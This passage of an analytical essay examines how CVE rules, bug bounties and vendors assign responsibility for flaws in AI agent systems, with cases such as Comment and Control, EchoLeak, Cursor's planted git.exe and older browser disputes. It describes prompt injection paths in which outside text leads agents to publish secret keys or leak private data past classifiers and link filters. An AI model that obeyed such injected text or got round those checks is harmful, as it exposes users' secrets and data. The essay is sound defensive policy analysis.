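Few agent systems have a contract that covers the combination of their parts. Someone who finds a dangerous combination usually sends a bug report to one company, which decides whether the problem is its own. If it agrees, it normally fixes the flaw before anyone publishes the details. It may also pay the reporter through a bug bounty, a programme whose published scope sets out which products and flaws qualify. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, gives the flaw a public identifier. Bug reports, bounties and CVE records all depend on the flaw belonging to a product with an owner.

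### Reporting the attack on Dana's laptop

Suppose a researcher reproduces the attack on Dana's laptop and reports it. The report would go through seven steps:

1. The researcher chooses a recipient. The candidates include the calendar company, the authors of the two tool servers, the harness's author and the laboratory that trained the model. Writing to one leaves the others unaware, but writing to all five means five conversations and a greater risk of a leak.
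2. The company checks the report against its scope. Scopes mostly cover a company's own products, so it is easy to turn away an attack that works only when another maker's tool is installed.
3. The company accepts or refuses. Anthropic refused LayerX's report of a similar attack because it fell outside the product's threat model. Every other company the researcher approaches could give a similar reason.
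4. A CNA assigns a CVE identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must name at least one affected product, and a CNA may not assign identifiers outside its own scope. One record could name both of Dana's tools, but a maker's scope usually covers only the maker's own products.
5. Someone scores the severity, usually on a scale from 0 to 10 called CVSS. Its current version separates harm to the vulnerable product from harm to other systems. The score would therefore depend on which product the record named, since the calendar server itself came to no harm.
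6. The maker publishes an advisory that tells customers what to do. The useful advice here is not to combine a calendar with a program runner, so each maker would have to warn its customers about somebody else's product.
7. The maker repairs the flaw and announces which version contains the repair. Security scanners look for outdated versions, so they would not notice two up-to-date tools that are dangerous together.

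### What counts as a vulnerability, and who decides

The current CNA rules took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to cause harm, or as a set of conditions that allows a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The second definition suits a combination of tools because it does not require any one of them to be defective. An implicit policy could include a user's expectation that a calendar entry cannot run programs, which was LayerX's argument against Anthropic.

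Other rules help the makers. Under one, CNAs should not count a well-documented or commonly understood change to the default settings as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it. Dana made such a change by turning off the confirmation prompts, as did the users of Claude Desktop whom Anthropic held responsible. But people may not commonly understand that this lets a calendar entry start a program.

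CNAs also should not count getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A maker could use this rule to refuse a report that contains only a new wording that fools the model. It could not refuse a report just because the product uses AI, since the rules forbid CNAs from deciding based on the type of technology alone.

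The supplier of the product usually decides first whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If it says yes, other CNAs should agree. If it says no and the flaw is still private, the reporter has to open a formal dispute. Once the flaw is public, a refusal or 72 hours of silence means that a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an identifier. MITRE (2026) runs a "CNA of last resort" that typically steps in when a supplier has no CNA or when somebody has successfully disputed a decision. A researcher whose report a company has refused can therefore get a record faster by publishing the flaw, which is an odd incentive in a system meant to support private reporting.

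The CVE Board (2026), which approves the rules, discussed a refusal of this kind in January. A vendor had not considered a reported issue a vulnerability. Another CNA disputed this on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. Board members acknowledged that ambiguous wording had confused people about when the 72-hour limit for assigning an identifier starts. It was meant to start once someone had determined that a vulnerability existed, not when the report arrived.

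Even when CNAs agree that there is a vulnerability, each can expect another to assign the identifier. The November minutes of the CVE Board (2025) call this the "Spider-Man" effect, in which several CNAs point at each other, often while attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A working group was testing "Dibs", a shared channel where a CNA can claim an assignment, and had used it in more than ten cases by then. Dibs helps when several CNAs could assign an identifier and none has started, but not when every maker denies that the flaw is in its product.

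When a disagreement isn't resolved, a CNA can mark the record as disputed and explain why. Members of the CVE Program that display the record must show both the status and the explanation. According to the October minutes of the CVE Board (2025), some participants wanted a panel to settle such cases, while others preferred to show both positions and let readers decide. For a flaw in a combination of components, showing both positions may be more accurate, but customers still have to work out what to do.

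### One record or many

When a flaw affects several products, the CNA rules determine how many records it gets:

| Situation | Number of records |
|---|---|
| The products contain the same vulnerable code | One, which all the products share |
| The products use another product's function or specification, and a secure way to use it exists | One for each product known to be vulnerable |
| The products use another product's function or specification, and no secure way to use it exists | One |
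| The CNA is unsure whether a secure way exists | One for each product known to be vulnerable |

The table applies to the dispute over MCP's STDIO transport, in which Anthropic's SDK starts whatever program an application names. A developer can use the SDK securely by writing the command into the application's code. OX Security, whose researchers want the SDK changed, accepts that this is safe. The rules therefore support Anthropic on this point. They call for a separate record for each product that lets an outsider choose the command, and a dozen products have one.

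To get a single record for everyone, the researchers would have to show that the SDK's own code is vulnerable, perhaps because it has an insecure default. Under the August rules, CNAs should treat default settings as vulnerabilities if they are surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable, but may excuse those that are well documented and widely known. A command runs even when the SDK then reports an error, which is surprising. However, the documented purpose of STDIO is to start local programs, and it isn't clear that the SDK's behaviour is a "setting". The revised guidance arrived four months after the dispute began, and the CVE Program may not apply it to existing records. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, a commentary on the 2024 version, had already criticised the rules as ambiguous about flaws in dependencies, protocols and frameworks.

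The CVE counting rule is a poor guide to fault. If there is even one secure way to use a function, each product that misuses it gets a separate record, however many developers fail to find the secure way. If a dozen teams misuse a badly designed function, there will be a dozen records against those teams and none against the designer. A reader who judges fault by counting CVE records would blame the teams, but the count would be the same whoever was at fault.

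For language models, the rule's result depends on whether one considers the model alone or the whole system. David C of the NCSC doubts that anyone can fully stop a model from confusing instructions with data. If there were no secure way to use a model on outside text, the rule would require a single record covering every product that uses one this way, which would be useless to a customer. But David C also recommends limiting what the rest of the system can do. If such limits make a product secure enough, each application that lacks them gets its own record.

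### Prompt injection in the catalogue of weaknesses

A CVE record identifies one flaw and should also classify it using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of weakness. The entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427. As reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, it covers a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to fail to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. Although the error occurs in the model, the entry places the weakness in how the product builds its prompts, which the harness or the application does.

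CIRCL's *CWE-1427* files the entry under command injection, an older kind of flaw in which a program lets outside text become part of a command. This resembles the comparison with SQL injection that David C warned against. Another entry, CWE-1426, covers failure to validate an AI system's output, according to Cisco. It might apply to a harness that passed the model's request straight to Dana's program runner. A CNA could thus describe the attack as a badly built prompt or as an unchecked output, and the application would be at fault either way.

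GCVE also lists CVE-2024-3303, a record that uses the prompt injection entry. It covers a flaw that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a service for hosting software projects. GitLab controlled both the private data and the feature that leaked it. The record names the affected versions and GitLab could repair its own product, so the process worked as intended.

The CVE Program's other work on AI also concentrates on applications. Its AI working group drafted a playbook in 2025 on when flaws such as prompt injection should get identifiers, and told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. That assessment may be partly circular, because a CVE record must name a product and its versions, which are easier to identify for a flaw in an application than for a model's general tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources.

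The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies become CNAs for flaws they find in other makers' software. If the supplier is a CNA, they must leave the assignment to the supplier. They also must not assign an identifier when strangers can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. LangFlow, one of the products in the STDIO dispute, would be a hard case because its public installations are common but arguably unsupported.

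The rules let a CNA recognise a new vulnerability when technology or attitudes make an old practice unsafe, as happened with sending data over networks without encryption. Configuration files that start programs were acceptable when only people edited them. Now that agents edit them too, sometimes on a stranger's instructions, a CNA could treat the same design as a vulnerability without finding that its designers had made a mistake.

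### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked on three agents that run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Each agent read text that outsiders can post on GitHub and could run commands in an environment that also held secret keys. The injected text made the agent collect keys and publish them through GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported how the three companies responded:

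| Agent | Where the attacker put the text | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed code change | $100 | Blocked one command-line tool |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | $1,337 | Added protective instructions for the model |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

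The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, but the attack on Copilot required someone to assign it the attacker's issue. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* traces two of the reports. Anthropic received its report in October 2025, and in November it raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100. This was the smallest of the bounties, even though Anthropic had rated the flaw critical. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid in March. The payments show only that the companies thought the reports were worth something, not how serious the flaws were or whose fault they were.

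None of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier when Guan went public. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Guan as certain that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning they had set their projects to keep using it. Without an advisory or CVE, vulnerability scanners could not warn these users. Anthropic had updated the security section of its documentation, but only people who went back to read it would see the change.

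The companies had a reason to hesitate, because a CVE record normally points customers to a safe version and it is doubtful that one existed. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent kept the same tools after the change, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle, though the attack text would need updating. Guan had not tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix. Microsoft has separately reported that another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose secrets when it processed untrusted material.

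Under the CNA rules, however, CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, and should publish a flaw if people other than its supplier need to act or assess their risk. Anyone still using an old version needed to do both. These rules are recommendations, so a CNA can depart from them. Microsoft itself has assigned an identifier to a prompt injection flaw in Copilot Studio. The problem here may be "architectural", but one company designed the agent, chose its tools and decided to run it beside secret keys.

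### Mindgard and Cursor

The dispute between Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI products, and the maker of the code editor Cursor concerned how Cursor looked for the program Git on Windows. When Cursor opened a project, it searched several places, including the project's own folder. If a stranger had put a program named git.exe there, Cursor ran it without asking, and did so repeatedly while the project was open. This required no prompt injection, no model error and no fault in another company's tool.

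According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026), Mindgard researchers emailed their report on 15 December 2025, the day they found the flaw, and got no reply. A month later, Cursor's head of security explained that an automated invitation to the company's private bounty programme had failed. HackerOne, which handles the programme's reports, closed the resubmitted report as out of scope, then reopened it the same day after reproducing the attack and passed it to Cursor. The researchers asked for updates from February to April and received none of substance, so they published the details on 14 July.

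In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor took responsibility for the slow communication but defended the decision on scope. It operates under a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which repositories, prompts, MCP servers and tools to bring in. Its bounty generally excludes reports that depend on malicious material already being present. Cursor also pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows and required a file with a specific name in a specific location. Customers who work with risky projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode.

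Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) replies that customers can share responsibility only for decisions they can see. Developers open unfamiliar projects to inspect them, and nothing told them that opening a folder would run a program. Workspace Trust was off by default, and turning it on disabled the agent in untrusted projects. Other developer tools had received CVE records for similar flaws, and their makers had fixed them by having the tools look for Git only in trusted places. Mindgard accepts that a company may limit its bounty as it likes, but argues that whether to pay for a report is a separate question from whether to protect customers.

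Mindgard has the better case. Cursor's choice of where to look for Git caused the problem, and Cursor could fix it without anyone else's help. Cursor announced in an August update that version 3.13.25 and later no longer run the planted file. Cursor's scope rule is harder to dismiss for agents in general, since customers choose which servers to connect. But prompt injection always depends on malicious material in something the agent reads, so the rule, taken literally, would exclude nearly every report of it.

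The CVE system responded faster than the company once the flaw was public. VulnCheck, another CNA, reserved an identifier the next day and published the record on 17 July. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) scores the flaw 8.7 on the current CVSS scale and 8.8 on the previous one. As updated on 28 July, the record named no fixed version and treated every version as affected unless listed otherwise. An outside CNA can record a flaw but depends on the maker to learn when the flaw has been fixed.

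A customer described the effect of that missing information in a post on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026). The customer's security team had stopped using Cursor after the disclosure. The press quoted the company as saying it had dealt with the issue on 13 July, and the customer's own tests suggested that the planted file no longer ran. But at that point the company's statement mentioned only Workspace Trust, so the customer could not tell the security team whether the code had changed.

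The flaw had an obvious owner and a well-known repair, but the report still took seven months to get a public answer. Repairs can therefore be delayed by things other than unclear ownership. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said that AI tools were finding more vulnerabilities and adding to the work at every stage, from triage to repair. A team with too many reports may be quicker to close those outside its scope.

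### Whether to report every successful injection

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Zenity's Michael Bargury argues that private reporting is often the wrong response to prompt injection because nobody can fix it. A company that receives a report blocks the wording in it, and researchers find another that works, often on the same day. Calling the problem "fixed" then gives customers a false sense of security. The underlying risk comes from how much power the maker gave the agent, and customers can judge that risk only if they see what an attacker can do with that power.

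Bargury would treat injections like malware. When security firms find a new malicious program, they publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file, so that everyone can block it. They do not report it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Bargury would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

Publishing injections would inform customers about the risk, as Bargury wants, but would not protect them the way sharing malware hashes does. A hash lets defenders recognise one exact file without helping anyone write another. A published injection is itself the attack, and an attacker can reword it to get past a filter that looks for it.

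Private reports can also lead to lasting repairs. OpenAI trains its agents on attacks that have succeeded, which makes them more resistant to similar ones. A successful injection also often reveals a mistake that ordinary software can correct, such as keys stored where the agent can read them. In Comment and Control, attackers could have changed the wording of the injected text, but a company that removed the keys or the unnecessary tools would have limited the damage even from wordings nobody had tried yet.

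Reporters could therefore describe the attack path and include the wording only as proof that it works. They would state where outside text enters, which tool the model then calls, whose authority the call uses and where the harm occurs. The maker could then repair the path instead of only blocking a sentence. The report would also be harder to refuse under the CNA rule on imperfect detection, because it would no longer be a claim that a filter missed something. Bargury's demand for publicity still applies when the maker intends to leave the path open, because customers need to know about it and keeping the report private protects them only until an attacker finds the same path.

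### Coordinating several owners

Other parts of the software industry already have ways to deal with flaws that affect several makers. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes guidelines for disclosure among many parties. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring the affected makers into one discussion and help them agree on a publication date. This approach would have suited Comment and Control, since Guan found the same pattern in three companies' agents and each company chose its own repair. A coordinator could have asked all three about the shared cause, which was that the agents read strangers' text while having access to powerful tools and secret keys.

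A coordinator cannot force a maker to accept a flaw, but the makers would at least see each other's answers. The author of the program runner on Dana's laptop might say that the harness should check where a request came from, while the harness's author assumes the program runner does. Without a coordinator, each could discuss the report separately and close it without learning that nobody performed the check.

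The CVE Program is also trying to make records more useful when products share a component. The program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, begun on 1 April 2026, that lets suppliers add information to the records for components in their products. The CVE Board gives the example of Microsoft adding its own status to a record for curl, a widely used data transfer program. A similar record for MCP's SDK could list which applications let outsiders choose the command and which do not. That would describe the STDIO problem better than a dozen unconnected records, but somebody would first have to accept that the SDK deserves a record.

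Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommend a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and wide-scope disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also want shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. Under a wide scope, a triager could not reject a report of the attack on Dana's laptop merely because it involved another maker's tool.

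More than a year after that proposal, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that most programmes still treated AI systems like ordinary programming interfaces and had no categories for AI-specific failures. It suggested that a US federal profile, then in draft, could lead agencies to add such categories and change their repair deadlines for AI agents, where a conventional patch may not apply.

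## Whether the description of a flaw decides which layer is changed

The category chosen on a reporting form can determine which team reads the report. A company might send a "model error" to the people who train the model and a "missing permission check" to the people who write the harness, even when both labels describe the same leak. If each team repairs only what it owns, the choice of label effectively determines which layer is changed.

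It is plausible that the description of a flaw decides which layer is changed, but this is hard to test because the decision could also shape the description. A company that has already decided not to change its product has a reason to describe the flaw as somebody else's. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a flaw is described as belonging to one component but repaired in another. Two disputes between browser makers are useful because both are old enough to have clear outcomes.

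### Internet Explorer and Firefox in 2007

Some links start a program instead of opening a web page. A link that begins with "mailto:" starts an email program, and Firefox had registered "firefoxurl:" so that other Windows programs could open pages in Firefox. When a user clicked such a link in Internet Explorer, Windows started Firefox with a command that contained the link in quotation marks. An attacker could put another quotation mark inside the link. Firefox then treated that mark as the end of the link and the rest as start-up options, one of which could run the attacker's code.

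Either browser could have prevented this. Internet Explorer could have escaped the quotation mark, replacing it with a code that the next program treats as ordinary text. Firefox could have refused dangerous options that arrived with a link.

Greg MacManus of the security firm iDefense reported the problem to both makers on 13 June 2007. According to iDefense's *Multiple Vendor Multiple Product URI Handler Input Validation Vulnerability* (2007), Microsoft replied the next day that the behaviour was documented and referred to its developer instructions. The sample program in those instructions had the same weakness, so a developer who copied it would have followed the specification and built a vulnerable product.

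The dispute became public on 10 July. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, blamed Internet Explorer in *Security Issue in URL Protocol Handling on Windows* and recommended browsing with Firefox instead, but it also promised to patch Firefox as "defense in depth", an extra protection in case another one fails. Microsoft denied that its browser was at fault and had no plans to change it, according to Virus Bulletin's *Controversy over IE-to-Firefox exploit* (2007). eWeek's *Another URL Handling Bug Hits IE* quotes Microsoft as concluding that this was "not a vulnerability in a Microsoft product".

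In *Enriching the Web Safely*, Diorinos explained the Internet Explorer team's view that the program receiving a link has to check whether it is safe, because a browser can start any number of programs, each with its own options, and cannot check the link for all of them. LangChain made much the same argument about its MCP library 19 years later. The argument was weak for Internet Explorer, because a browser can escape a quotation mark without knowing the receiving program's options. iDefense pointed out that the internet standard for links already required such escaping.

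Mozilla released Firefox 2.0.0.5 on 17 July, which stopped Firefox from accepting the bad data but did not repair Internet Explorer (Mozilla, 2007). Six days later, Mozilla admitted in *Related Security Issue in URL Protocol Handling on Windows* (2007) that Firefox also passed bad links to other programs. Jesper Johansson, the security expert who had pointed this out, had earlier defended Internet Explorer's behaviour. The next version, announced on 30 July, escaped spaces and quotation marks before passing a link to another program (Mozilla, 2007).

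Mozilla had now changed how Firefox both received and sent links. Microsoft changed less. In mid-July it replaced the sample program in its instructions and added a warning. In October it acknowledged a related flaw, in which some Windows computers with Internet Explorer 7 mishandled malformed links, including email links. Microsoft had earlier denied this flaw too, and in *Additional Details and Background on Security Advisory 943521* (2007) it admitted that it had given the news publisher Heise "an incorrect set of talking points". It patched Windows in November and treated the flaw as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2007-3896 (Microsoft, 2007).

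The original dispute was about links that other companies' programs handle, and Microsoft did not change its position on those. A director of its security response centre was asked in October whether Microsoft would change how Windows processes them and answered "We have no plans", according to Computerworld's *Microsoft explains Windows URI patch strategy*. Microsoft accepted that it might have been able to block the attacks in Windows, but said this could stop other companies' programs from working as intended.

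Three organisations described the disputed flaw differently, all under the number CVE-2007-3670. The CVE record, as reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2007-3670* (2007), places the flaw in Internet Explorer and mentions the debate over its location. CERT Coordination Center's *Mozilla Firefox URL protocol handling vulnerability* (2007) names Firefox in its title and gives Microsoft's status as "Unknown". iDefense attributed the flaw to "interaction between programs".

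The description of a flaw does not have to decide the repair. The clearest evidence is that Mozilla patched Firefox while insisting that the fault was Internet Explorer's. Under the official description, Microsoft should have changed how Internet Explorer passed links to Firefox, but three months later it had still not agreed to do so. The CERT Coordination Center's title fits the repair better, but the centre first published its note on 11 July, a day after Mozilla had promised the patch.

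### Safari and Windows in 2008

When a Windows program starts, it loads libraries of shared code. Internet Explorer 7 loaded some of these by name without specifying their location, so Windows searched a list of folders that could include the user's desktop. In *Internet Explorer 7*, the researcher Aviv Raff (posting as avivra, 2006) warned that the browser would run a malicious library placed in one of those folders, though an attacker still needed a way to put it there. Raff reported that Microsoft intended to fix this only in future versions of Windows.

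Apple's Safari browser on Windows saved downloads to the desktop by default, without asking. In May 2008, Nitesh Dhanjani told Apple that a malicious web page could use this to cover a desktop with unwanted files, a trick that became known as carpet bombing. In its reply, quoted in The Mac Observer's *StopBadware.org Urges Apple to Deal with Safari Carpet Bombing Issue*, Apple offered to record the report as an enhancement request and added that "we are not treating this as a security issue".

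Each maker had thus declined to treat its own half of the problem as urgent. The SANS Internet Storm Center explained how the two halves together let a stranger run code on the computer. The victim visited a malicious site in Safari, which saved a library to the desktop. When the victim later opened Internet Explorer from the desktop, it loaded the library.

On 30 May, Microsoft (2008) published an advisory that called the combination a "blended threat" and named both causes. It advised users to pick another download folder in Safari. On 19 June, Apple released a new version of Safari for Windows (Apple, 2008). Safari now asked before saving a file and no longer saved to the desktop by default. Even so, in *About the security content of Safari 3.1.2 for Windows*, Apple located the problem in "how the Windows desktop handles executables".

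Microsoft released its patches on 14 April 2009, almost ten months after Apple's and more than two years after Raff's warning. Windows now searched its system folder for libraries before the current folder. Microsoft (2009) acknowledged that full protection also required turning on a setting in Internet Explorer. Microsoft's *MS09-014* (2009), the post announcing the Internet Explorer update, was subtitled "Addressing the Safari Carpet Bomb vulnerability". Both companies had now changed their own software, and each had named the other's product when it did so.

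Apple described and handled the same Safari behaviour differently on Windows and on the Mac. According to NVD's *CVE-2008-2540*, Apple considered the downloads a vulnerability only because Microsoft's products could load libraries from the desktop. On the Mac, it regarded the same behaviour as a design issue. Dark Reading's *Google Chrome also prone to similar attacks* reported, long after the Windows repair, that Apple had still not changed the Mac version.

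The danger was also different. A file that Safari saved on a Mac might fill the disk, or the user might be tempted to open it, but Apple knew of no program there that would load it automatically. Apple may have responded to the danger and chosen its words to match.

Among the browser cases, the sequence on Windows best supports the framing claim. Raff's report covered only the library search and Dhanjani's only the downloads, and neither led to a prompt fix. Apple changed Safari three weeks after Microsoft described the whole path. But Microsoft's advisory also showed that the combination could run code, and it came from the maker of the operating system. A description that names every step may be more persuasive simply because it contains more evidence.

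### EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP case

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's internal data. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email made Copilot leak that kind of data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May and Aim Labs published its findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

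Microsoft assigned the CVE identifier itself. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes an information disclosure vulnerability in one product. Aim Labs gave a broader description, tracing the attack to design flaws typical of assistants that retrieve documents to answer questions. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) called the attack a variant of one already seen in a dozen products, in which an attacker's text leads the model to collect private data and put it in the address of a link to the attacker's server.

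It is hard to tell which layer Microsoft changed. The CVE record lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, meaning it runs only on the provider's computers, and gives no version number. Customers had nothing to install, and outsiders could not compare the old software with the new.

Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, explain that the attack got past several defences, including a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a filter meant to remove links. Both belong to the software around the model. Microsoft could have blocked this attack by strengthening either one, but the model would still have been as likely to obey a stranger, and an attacker who found another way past the defences could have used the same path again. To close that path permanently, Microsoft would have to remove one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, for example by keeping outside email away from private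 documents.

The GitHub MCP case is the closest match to EchoLeak in mechanism. In both, a stranger's text led an agent to send private data out through a permitted channel. Microsoft owns both Copilot and GitHub, but it recorded EchoLeak as a flaw in Copilot, whereas Invariant Labs attributed the GitHub leak to the agent system, not the server's code.

Microsoft repaired Copilot for all its customers, whereas GitHub's main repair, lockdown mode, was optional. We would expect this difference if descriptions steered repairs, since the flaw whose description named a product got the more complete response.

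Who controlled the parts could explain the difference equally well. Microsoft ran Copilot as a single service, whereas GitHub ran its tool server, Anthropic made the harness, and the user chose the token. GitHub also had a good reason to make lockdown optional, because lockdown blocks bug reports from outsiders.

The GitHub Agentic Workflows leak is a partial check, because GitHub ran most of the system. Expert Insights blamed the leak on a misconfigured agent, which implied that the deployer was at fault. But GitHub's gateway now blocks the leak's path by default. If GitHub made that change in response to the leak, who controlled the system was a better predictor of where the repair was made than how the flaw was described.

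### The cases compared

The table covers the main cases in which makers or researchers had to decide which layer a flaw belonged to. When the sides disagreed, it gives both descriptions.

| Case | Description used | Party named | Layer changed | Path left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer and Firefox, 2007 | Bad data from the sender (Mozilla); unchecked input at the receiver (Microsoft) | Each other | Application: Firefox | Bad links from Internet Explorer to other programs |
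| Windows link handling, 2007 | No flaw, then a Windows flaw (Microsoft) | Microsoft | Operating system | Links that other makers' programs handle |
| Safari and Windows, 2008 | "Blended threat" (Microsoft); Windows desktop issue (Apple) | Both makers; Microsoft | Application, then operating system | Unprompted downloads on the Mac |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Information disclosure in one product | Microsoft | Application; exact part not public | The same pattern in other assistants |
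| GitHub MCP, 2025 | A flaw in the agent system, not in the server's code | No single maker | Tool: optional filter | Users with the filter off; text from other sources |
| MCP token rules, 2025 | Confused deputy | Servers between clients and other services | Protocol | Servers that ignore the rules |
| ChatGPT Atlas, 2025 | Prompt injection, compared to a scam | OpenAI's agent | Model: further training | Injections that the training did not cover |
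| Comment and Control, 2025–26 | Critical flaw (Anthropic); architectural limitation (GitHub) | Three agents' makers | Harness at Anthropic and Google; no change reported at GitHub | Strangers' text beside secret keys |
| Claude Desktop Extensions, 2026 | Missing safeguard (LayerX); outside the threat model (Anthropic) | Anthropic; the user | None reported | Calendar entry to program runner |
| STDIO transport, 2026 | Unsafe design (OX Security); expected behaviour (Anthropic) | SDK's maker; application authors | Application, in some products | SDK still starts any program |
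| GitHub Agentic Workflows, 2026 | Misconfigured agent (Expert Insights) | The deployer | Harness: gateway rules | Deployers who turn the rules off |
| Cursor and the planted Git program, 2026 | Unsafe search for Git (Mindgard); shared responsibility (Cursor) | Cursor; the customer | Application | Customers who have not updated |

Descriptions seem to match repairs in many rows partly because a dispute produces at least two descriptions, and one of them will usually fit whichever repair follows. In the STDIO case, the repairs fit the SDK makers' account and contradict the researchers'. Had Anthropic changed the SDK, the same case would have seemed to show that the researchers' description determined the repair. A fair test requires choosing in advance whose description counts.

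Mozilla, Apple and Cursor each changed its own product while defending a description of the flaw that put responsibility elsewhere. If the description that counts is the one from the maker who did the repair, these three cases are enough to reject the claim that descriptions always decide repairs. They cannot show how often descriptions have a weaker influence, such as making one repair somewhat more likely than another.

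Comment and Control separates the effect of the reporter's description of a flaw from the effect of the maker's. Guan reported the same kind of attack to three companies, and each responded differently, so a common description of the attack did not lead to the same repair. GitHub's response fits its own description of the flaw as an architectural limitation, but the company may have chosen that description because it had already decided not to remove the limitation.

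The cases are also a biased sample. Most are included because someone argued about them in public, and little is written about flaws that a developer acknowledges and quietly fixes in the right layer. Descriptions may matter more in those undisputed cases, because no one is defending a position, or less, because the right fix is obvious.

### Severity, publicity, ease and control

Severity helps explain whether a maker acts. Apple changed Safari once the unwanted downloads could lead to code execution. But LayerX gave the Claude Desktop flaw the highest possible score, and Anthropic still declined to act. Severity also does little to explain which layer is changed, since a flaw in a chain of four parts is equally serious whichever part somebody repairs.

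A flaw's severity rating also depends partly on how the flaw is described. Mozilla rated the 2007 flaw critical, while the US government's database scored it 4.3 out of 10 and classed it as a kind of website scripting flaw. According to Constantin, Manifold Security rated the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome as high by default and critical once a user turns on the "Act without asking" mode. Someone who treats that mode as the user's own choice would rate the flaw less severe than someone who treats it as part of the product.

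Publicity seems to affect when vendors make changes. Microsoft defended its instructions for developers when iDefense reported the problem privately, then rewrote them a month later, a week after the dispute became public. Cursor fixed its flaw around the time Mindgard published its findings. EchoLeak is an exception, since Microsoft fixed it before the researchers published. The STDIO dispute attracted much attention but did not change how the SDK starts a program.

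The work and disruption a repair would cause explain where it is made better than the description of the flaw does. Mozilla could make Firefox refuse bad options without disturbing anyone else's software, whereas Microsoft feared that a change in Windows would break other companies' programs. The 2009 patches are a clearer example because the library flaw, its CVE number and the maker were the same for Windows XP and Windows 2000, yet Windows XP got the full repair and Windows 2000 did not. Repairing Windows 2000 fully would have required Microsoft to redesign a significant part of the system, making it incompatible with existing programs. Microsoft also said it knew of no workable attack on Windows 2000, so the danger may have been lower as well.

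A maker can only attempt repairs to what it controls. In 2007, Microsoft explicitly took responsibility for links that Windows itself handles and left the rest to the programs that had registered for them. What each maker controlled probably determined both how the flaw was described and where it was repaired. Descriptions could therefore seem to influence repairs even if nobody ever acted on one.

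A maker that controls a layer may still not repair it, though, as Anthropic's response to LayerX showed. A maker can also break an attack path without controlling all of it, as Mozilla and Apple each did by changing only their own end. These cases suggest that control and cost narrow the choice of layer, while publicity and severity affect how soon somebody acts. Any effect of the description would be in addition to these.

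### Where wording could still matter

If the description of a flaw influences which layer is changed, it most likely does so when a triager first reads the report and decides whether it is in scope and who should handle it. At that stage, few people have examined the code, and the summary may be most of what the triager knows.

In October 2025, Anthropic reportedly classed a report by the researcher Johann Rehberger as a model safety matter, then later reversed that decision. The report described how an attacker could get a user's data out of Claude through its file interface. If this account is right, the classification changed while the flaw stayed the same, which makes the episode more informative than most comparisons between products. It would show that a label can delay a report, but not that the label decides the repair, because the team that eventually accepts a report still has to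 choose which layer to change.

Labels can also mislead people further along the chain. Andrew Storms of nCircle Network Security told Computerworld in 2007 that the program at the end of a chain has no information about what earlier programs have checked. A description that names only the last program can lead its maker to add a check there, and the sender's maker may never hear about the problem. Mozilla found the sending half of its own flaw only after repairing the receiving half, and admitted that it should have caught the second problem while fixing the first.

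### A study that could settle the question

EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP leak are the best available pair with similar mechanisms and different descriptions, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the description. An experiment could hold everything else constant. Researchers would build one agent with one known attack path and give all the engineers the same code, logs and demonstration, varying only the summary at the top. Each engineer would read one of three summaries: that the model obeyed a stranger, that the harness let outside text lead to a command, or that the agent's permissions were too broad. Each would then propose a repair.

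This would not need an enormous sample. Suppose that 50% of engineers choose to change the harness after reading the summary about the model, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 65% among those who read the summary about the harness. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

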